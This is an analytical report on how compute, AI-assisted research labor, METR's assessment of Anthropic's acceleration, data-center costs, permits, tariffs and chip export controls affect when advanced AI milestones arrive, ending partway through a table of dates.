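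If Naam's figures are right, month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability are about nine doublings away instead of four. Halving compute growth now would then delay them by 33 months instead of 16, even if time horizons on real work double as quickly as on METR's tasks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, which suggests that horizons on real work double more slowly. If so, the milestone is further away, and a compute slowdown would delay it longer.

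## Does compute still set the pace when AI does the research?

AI could soon give developers far more research labor than they could hire. Algorithms might then improve so quickly that AI progress outpaces hardware growth. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If progress comes to depend mainly on how many experiments they can run, compute will limit it more than it does now.

Whether compute still sets the pace depends on how well extra labor can make up for missing compute, which nobody has measured directly. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, where progress has roughly doubled in speed. Analysts disagree about how much of that speedup came from AI and how much came from the extra chips that AI made worth buying.

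### Labor and compute as inputs to research

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

*algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Labor here means the work of people and AI systems, and research compute means mainly the chips that run experiments. Doubling labor makes algorithms improve 1.46 times as fast, doubling compute makes them improve 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes them improve exactly twice as fast. The exponent 0.45 is the elasticity of research to compute, the percentage change in the speed of research when compute changes by 1 percent. Halving research compute would slow progress by 27 percent, and a developer could make up for that with 1.8 times as much labor. The elasticity assumed in METR's eight-parameter model is higher, between about 0.5 and 0.9.

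Labor can always replace compute in Greenblatt's formula, though at a worsening rate. A more general formula uses ρ, the measure of substitution from Davidson's takeoff model:

*progress = (0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

As ρ approaches zero, this turns into Greenblatt's version. Davidson used −0.5. If both inputs equal 1 today and research compute stays there, progress speeds up as follows:

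| Research labor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| 100× | 12.6× | 3.9× | 2.2× |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4.9× | 2.2× |

The columns hardly differ when labor doubles, so we can learn little from AI's early effects on research about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. If the inputs are hard to substitute for each other, compute also matters more as labor grows. At ρ = −0.5, halving research compute would slow progress by 29 percent today, but by 47 percent once labor has grown a hundredfold.

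### Can software keep accelerating on fixed hardware?

Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The formulas above put a rough number on what the loop needs. Let φ be the percentage by which useful research labor grows when software efficiency rises by 1 percent. Labor's exponent of 0.55 covers the second stage. For the third, take the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used for how far algorithms improve as research inputs grow. Progress then accelerates on fixed hardware if

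*φ × 0.55 × 0.95 > 1*

This requires φ to be above 1.9, so each doubling of efficiency would have to multiply useful AI labor by about 3.8. Running twice as many copies of the same AI only doubles labor, so the rest would have to come from AIs that are better at research. If research needed no experiments, labor's exponent would be 1 and a factor of just over two would be enough. With ρ at −0.5, the requirement rises as labor grows, and after a tenfold increase in labor, each doubling of efficiency would have to multiply labor by about 14.

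Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in labor. He has changed his view of the second stage only slightly. He also worries that many of the best algorithms may appear only with larger training runs, as the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest. In that case, progress on fixed hardware would slow even with plenty of labor.

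### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside study of these questions on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

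METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x under other ways of handling the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's overall estimate, about 2x with a range of 1.3x to 3x, covers only well-specified tasks. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier after reading the assessment.

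It is harder to establish how much of this is due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic told METR that it removed much of the supporting evidence to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to compute, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it too.

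Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

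Reasoning models, rather than coding agents, may explain the faster progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous page of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's trend shows no such break until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of its four measures of capability.

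nostalgebraist's account fits the public scores about as well as METR's does. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning that might separate the two and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't follow how it got there.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI did double the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra assumes that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and that training compute keeps growing at its old pace. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. To allow for uncertainty about AI's role, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x for the speedup in algorithms. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4- to 9-fold.

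Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor. Cotra's rough guess is 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses standard economic models to infer from this increase that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

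### Did AI or research compute do it?

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute stays on its earlier trend. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to raise it. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas to test, so the company benefits from providing *K* times as much compute to test them. In Greenblatt's formula, progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, leaving 20 percent for other causes.

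The extra compute also lowers the estimate of how much AI helps each researcher. Making algorithms improve three times as fast takes 7.4 times as much labor if research compute stays on its previous trend, but only 3 times as much if compute rises in proportion.

METR's findings are compatible with this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments, and a company that keeps adding chips for experiments wouldn't look short of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

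The weak point is the assumption that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers, so each addition probably costs more than the last. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80 percent of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled.

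That sounds extreme, but the headline claim that AI's share is below half fails at a much smaller cost increase. In the same formula, about 15 percent per doubling brings AI's share of the whole acceleration back to half. Two other considerations point to a larger share for compute. Labor may not easily replace compute, as the researcher's remark suggests, and AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which is weak evidence that labor's exponent is below 0.55. Research compute therefore likely contributed a good deal, but it is much less certain that AI contributed less than half.

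Public data can't settle whether compute still sets the pace when AI does the research. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers the company's total spending, which includes compute for customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how the company divides its compute at one point in time, but only figures for several years would show whether research compute grew faster once AI began to help with the research.

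The dispute also affects what the assessment implies about ceilings on algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved three times as fast while research compute stayed on its old path, they exceeded the 2.2x ceiling that applies at ρ = −1. Davidson concludes that METR's result rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck. If research compute also tripled, the result doesn't rule out any value of ρ, because tripling both inputs triples progress whatever ρ is.

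METR may have attributed the effect of the extra compute to AI because the compute became worth having only once AI could use it. If so, METR and Tadepalli could agree about what happened at Anthropic and differ only in how they divide the credit between AI and compute.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss and proposed using it to compare developers. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.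 Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls every six months by as much as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

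A developer can lower a model's loss by using more training compute or by using compute more efficiently. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That would suggest algorithms are improving faster than hardware.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied the delayed improvements, together with compute it had not yet put to use, in a few quick steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

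If gw is right, it is fairer to include the stalled years in the average. On METR's two lines, loss has then fallen by about 0.06 a year since early 2024, which is less than three times the earlier rate, rather than seven times. A catch-up would also end once OpenAI had used up its backlog, whereas an acceleration from AI research might continue.

Much of what makes models more capable also doesn't show up in their loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due mostly to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same caution when publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover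 (2026) find it plausible that developers could reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by improving only the later stages of training.

### Why the split matters for limits on compute

Suppose that algorithms at Anthropic improve three times as fast as before because labor and research compute have both tripled relative to their earlier trends. Keeping research compute on its earlier trend would have limited the speed-up to 1.8 times. If training compute contributes as much to overall progress as algorithms did before the speed-up, this limit would have reduced overall progress from twice its earlier pace to 1.4 times. But if AI labor alone caused the speed-up, research compute was already on its earlier trend, so the limit would have changed nothing. This is why Tadepalli's analysis strengthens the case for research compute caps.

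A cap could have a larger effect once AI does most of the labor, because the AIs doing the research run on chips too. Larsen and Dean count that inference as research, so a cap that uses their definition would limit labor as well as experiments. If AI did all the work, halving the chips for both would immediately halve the speed of algorithmic progress, even if labor and compute could easily replace each other. Developers could recover some of that speed with software that gets more research out of each chip. But for the gains to keep compounding without more hardware, each doubling of efficiency would have to nearly quadruple the useful labor, or increase it even more if experiments are hard to replace.

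## Can subsidies, tariffs, permits and power rules change the date?

Developers can use chips for research only after someone has built them and connected them to power. Governments influence both steps, usually for reasons, such as jobs, trade and household electricity bills, that have little to do with when advanced AI arrives.

Government policies can change the cost of compute, how quickly companies turn money into working data centers, or how fast compute can grow over many years. Changes in cost barely affect when advanced AI arrives. A delay to every new data center could move the date by months. A lasting limit on compute growth could also move it by months, with a larger effect on more distant milestones.

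### What a data center costs

Epoch AI modeled a typical AI data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the construction cost over the life of the buildings and equipment brings the total to $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60 percent.

Electricity is a small part of the data center's cost. The model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra power for cooling and other overheads. Electricity would then cost about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total, so doubling its price would make the data center only 7 percent more expensive. The share would be about 5 percent if the owner had to replace the servers after three years and 8 percent if they lasted seven.

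Waiting for electricity is much more expensive. If a finished data center full of servers sat idle for lack of a grid connection, the owner would lose about $630 million a month in capital costs, more than a year's electricity bill. Developers should therefore be willing to pay far more than the usual price to get power sooner.

### Tariffs

The United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, on January 15, 2026, but exempted chips for US data centers, research and startups (Thomson Reuters, *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority*, 2026). The tariff has therefore hardly affected the cost of AI compute in the country. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers brought in $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of the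 year and paid little or none of the tariff on them.

The exemption may not last. A government review that could end the exemption was due on July 1, but officials had still not published it in late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also announced plans for a broad semiconductor tariff that would spare companies that commit to US manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In early December President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, on companies that don't build US factories.

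As an illustration, suppose the exemption ended and a 25 percent tariff applied to the full price of servers. Servers are 60 percent of the cost of a data center, so the total would rise by 15 percent, and a fixed budget would buy that much less compute. In the worked example at the start, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, so the delay is:

*log(1.15) ÷ log(10.5) = 0.06 years, or about three weeks*

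A second estimate gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A 25 percent tariff on the hardware would raise the total by 17 percent, which corresponds to a delay of three and a half weeks.

A real tariff would probably cause a shorter delay than that. Chip makers might absorb some of the cost, cloud companies might raise their budgets, and some data centers might be built in other countries.

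Tariffs on chip-making equipment would act more slowly. The January proclamation identifies this equipment as a security concern, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) describes an order to negotiate trade agreements covering it. A tariff would make new US chip factories more expensive, which is the opposite of what the government wants.

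### Delays and limits on growth

This table, also illustrative, uses the same arithmetic to compare a tariff with policies that slow construction. It assumes that spending doesn't respond and that algorithms keep improving at their old rate. The first column of delays is for a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and the second is for one that needs a million times.

| Change | What it affects | Delay at 1,000× | Delay at 1,000,000× |
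|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | Cost | 10 days | 10 days |
| 25 percent tariff on servers | Cost | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 300 percent tariff on servers | Cost | 5 months | 5 months |
| Every new data center opens 3 months late | Speed | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Every new data center opens a year late | Speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold | Growth | 6 months | 12 months |

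If every new data center opened a year late, developers' compute would always be a year behind, or 3.5 times lower than it would otherwise have been. The milestone would slip by only six months because algorithms would keep improving during the wait. If researchers need more compute to find better algorithms, this delay and the one from slower growth would both be longer.

### Waiting for a grid connection

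More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including renewable power, storage and data centers, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency calculates that better use of existing grids, including more flexible connections, could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

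With a flexible connection, a data center gets power sooner if it agrees to draw less from the grid when other demand peaks. If it had to shut down completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose about three weeks of computing over five years, but opening even a month earlier would more than make up for that. On-site batteries or generators could reduce the loss.

In December 2025 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM, which runs the mid-Atlantic grid, to write clearer rules for data centers next to power plants. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* explains that PJM had to describe how these data centers could get provisional connections, request less than their full capacity, and connect faster.

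In June 2026 FERC went further and ordered the operators of six regional grids to justify or change their rules for large customers. They had until August 17 to respond, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) says the orders set no single national tariff, so terms can still differ by region. It compares the orders to earlier FERC proceedings that produced reasonable terms case by case while limiting litigation risk.

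These orders could speed up construction, but it is too early to say by how much. Developers and utilities still have to agree on individual contracts. Utility Dive reported in August that Microsoft was disputing the terms for its planned data centers in Wisconsin. It also reported that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood had accused an Illinois utility of using its monopoly to block a project.

Some US developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by generating their own power from natural gas. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* found from satellite images that about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. To run reliably, each project needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its data center uses. Developers can afford the extra capacity because electricity is a small part of their total cost, but gas turbines are also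 scarce. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, so developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

### Does electricity set a ceiling?

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice the current level (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It also warned of strain on electricity grids and disruption to equipment supply chains (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

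The agency's earlier 2026 report, which projected 950 terawatt-hours, describes shortages of grid connections, power equipment and chip-making capacity. The agency also expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. It thinks these shortages make much faster growth unlikely in the next few years, but that investment in relieving them could allow more growth after 2030.

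Even if data centers' total electricity use only doubles in five years, AI compute could grow much faster, because AI-focused data centers are growing faster than the rest and new chips do more with the same power. The earlier report projects that AI-focused data centers will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, which is growth of about 25 percent a year. In 2025 their electricity use rose 50 percent while the world's AI computing power tripled, which suggests that compute per unit of electricity doubled. If it kept doubling every year, compute could grow about 2.5-fold a year on the projected electricity supply, compared with its recent tripling every year.

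That is the slower growth rate in the table, and quarterly chip sales have been growing at the same rate. The match is only suggestive, because the figures for electricity and chips come from different organizations and cover different sets of machines, and efficiency may not keep doubling. The agency is also forecasting how much electricity data centers will use, rather than the most they could get. A leading developer could still grow faster for some years by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

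### Permits and local bans

A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centers that need over 100 megawatts of new power. This can shorten construction only if a federal permit is what is holding a project up. Many data centers are on private land, where state and local approval matters more, and a project with all its permits still needs a grid connection.

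Some states, by contrast, have been slowing data center development. In July 2026 New York became the first to impose a statewide pause, stopping state environmental permits for a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*. Data center requests in the state's connection queue totaled nearly 12 gigawatts in May. In August the governor of Texas paused new data center grid connections until officials complete an audit, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Both measures delay new data centers, but they would limit growth only if they lasted or spread.

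Other attempts have failed. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports that Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. Virginia, the world's largest data center market, defeated a bill that could have delayed final local approvals until July 2028, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*. Oregon chose a milder measure that affects only cost, barring new data centers from its largest property-tax break until at least partway through 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026).

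By August more than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions on data centers, which blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $64 billion would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts, and it is less than a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. If developers permanently lost 9 percent of their compute, the delay in the worked example would be about two weeks. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the $64 billion includes projects that are only delayed and some that companies may build elsewhere.

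The main gap in the evidence is how many projects move when a state blocks them. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reports that critics of the bill predicted it would push data centers into neighboring states, but they said this in a political debate, before anyone had seen the law in action. To estimate the effect on AI, a forecaster would need to know where blocked projects went, how long the move delayed them, and whether the developers rented other chips in the meantime. A ban in one state might delay a project by the months it takes to find another site. Bans in many states at once would be harder to avoid, especially if the remaining sites lacked power. Export rules could also hinder a move abroad.

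### Chip factories

Subsidies for chip factories would affect AI mainly by increasing how many chips the industry can make. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in US manufacturing incentives, equal to about 5 percent of the four cloud companies' planned investment in 2026. This comparison may understate the Act's influence, because a shortage of memory or packaging can delay a much larger amount of spending on data centers.

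New factories come too late to affect the nearest milestones. The Korean memory maker SK hynix began building a $4 billion plant in Indiana in August 2026 to package fast memory for AI chips, and plans to start mass production in the second half of 2029 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). Getting from construction to production would take about three years, as long as the entire wait in the worked example.

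Suppose new factories raised compute growth from 3.5-fold to 4-fold a year, starting three years from now. A more distant milestone, one that needs a million times today's effective compute, would then arrive in 5.7 years instead of 5.9, just under two months sooner. Even this small gain assumes that the factories add to world output. If a subsidy only leads a company to build in Arizona what it would have built in Taiwan, it makes the US supply more secure without bringing advanced AI any closer.

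Other policies can undo the effort to attract factories. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, dropped a $45 billion plan for two memory plants in New York. Lee reports that revenue from SK hynix's factory in China was supposed to help pay for the plants, but the company had struggled to get US permission to ship equipment there. The New York plants would have made flash storage, not the fast memory that is in short supply for AI processors, so losing them probably has little effect on AI compute.

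## What do chip export controls do to the timing?

Export controls deny advanced chips to buyers in particular countries, so they mainly affect when developers in those countries reach an AI milestone. They barely change when the first company in the world reaches it. US controls could put Chinese developers about half a year further behind for every year that their computing power doesn't grow.

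### From the first controls to the November 2026 rule

The Biden administration began requiring licenses for sales of certain advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later expanded the controls, with some reversals, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

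President Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later BIS began reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s but earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

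Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to stop this. According to BIS (2026), it treats remote access more like physical shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

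The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would need more than 50 years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into Grok 4. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centers that work as one. Chinese companies could still rent smaller numbers of chips in many unconnected places, which would help somewhat with serving customers but little with training a large model.

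Morrison Foerster notes that data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. US-based companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

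### What Congress is weighing

Congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
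- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give US allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval they needed to be added to the defense bill, which both houses still have to pass. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure. Beijing has objected to the current bills since July, when lawmakers first moved to add them to the defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

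Nvidia already can't legally sell Blackwell chips to China, so the 18-month ban would mostly prevent a future loosening. Tracking could have a more immediate effect. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott's committee that smugglers are bringing computers with the company's chips into China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds think a middle path is more likely than either bargaining with China or strictly enforcing the controls.

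### How a chip shortage slows a developer

A developer short of chips has to choose between training larger models, running experiments and serving customers. Training may suffer least at first. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even US companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a competitive one. But it has less compute left to deploy the model widely, try different approaches and support several strong companies. The resulting loss of revenue and discoveries slows the development of later models.

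New controls take time to have even this effect. Chips already in China keep working, overseas data centers can apply for licenses, and smuggled and domestic chips replace some of what Chinese companies can no longer buy. The shortage grows as US developers add chips that Chinese developers can't get.

In the worked example at the start, if a developer's compute stopped growing while its algorithms kept improving threefold a year, its effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 10.5-fold. The same progress would take 2.1 times as long, and the developer would fall about six months further behind for every year this lasted. It would fall behind faster if a lack of experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

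Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects something similar. It usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with its plans said this could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). That estimate covers only one company in the worst case, and progress might slow by less than the longer interval suggests, because each release could bring a larger improvement. But Moonshot does seem to need the chips. In July it was reportedly seeking more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a much larger model than its predecessor (Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026)).

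Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release is already late for reasons other than export controls. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that US companies' safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. The person also said the new chip export rule could delay the release further, from the end of the year to early 2027 or later.

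### The compute gap and the model gap

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to the Forethought paper *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and growing. RAND's 2025 figures give the United States 77 percent of the total and China 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4 to one. Export controls explain only part of this gap, because US companies also spend far more on data centers.

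The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This figure is better for predicting who reaches a milestone first, because a single company usually trains each model.

The US leads China in AI capability by months. Parrack puts the US lead in research at a few months, which fits the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models. That lag is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a gap of up to nine months.

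These figures roughly fit the compute gap. At the growth rate in the worked example, a developer with 3.5 times less compute would be about six months behind, and one with nine times less would be 11 months behind. Chinese developers seem to do about as well as their individual compute would predict, or slightly better, as one would expect if they also learn from US models.

### Can Chinese developers do without the chips?

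Chinese-made chips are part of the case that export controls gain little time, but they could arrive too late to affect a milestone that is two years away. China's largest chip maker, SMIC, can already produce AI processors, and a lasting ban gives Chinese companies more reason to buy them. But SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and the chips perform worse, according to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. To catch up, SMIC would need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with machines that only ASML has managed to build. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC still to be behind in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial. Domestic chips could still undermine controls in the 2030s.

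Efficiency gains are available sooner. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models roughly three to four times its size. If so, the design has partly made up for the delay to GLM-5.5.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disputes that such gains make chips less important. CNAS (2025) argues that a country with more compute can use the same methods at a larger scale and run more of the experiments that lead to new ones, so the gap between US and Chinese AI should widen if chip controls increasingly hold China back. The gap has barely widened so far, judging by the lag of open-weight models, which grew only slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. The argument about experiments may still be right, since Chinese companies were renting Nvidia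 chips abroad throughout that period.

Distillation may have helped Chinese developers more than efficiency has, by letting them stay close to US companies at much lower cost. The benefit shrinks when US companies detect and block the practice, as Z.ai's delay suggests. Distillation also helps developers match existing models more than it helps them take the lead, as does the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.

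Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, based on how these forces combine. In one, the United States keeps its lead by tightening controls and disrupting distillation. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the first outcome, but its pairing of the two policies fits the evidence from Z.ai, which faced both problems at once.

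### Three different dates

People who argue about whether controls "work" often have different dates in mind:

| Date | How controls affect it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer reaches a milestone | US developers may get chips that would have gone to China | At most about two weeks sooner |
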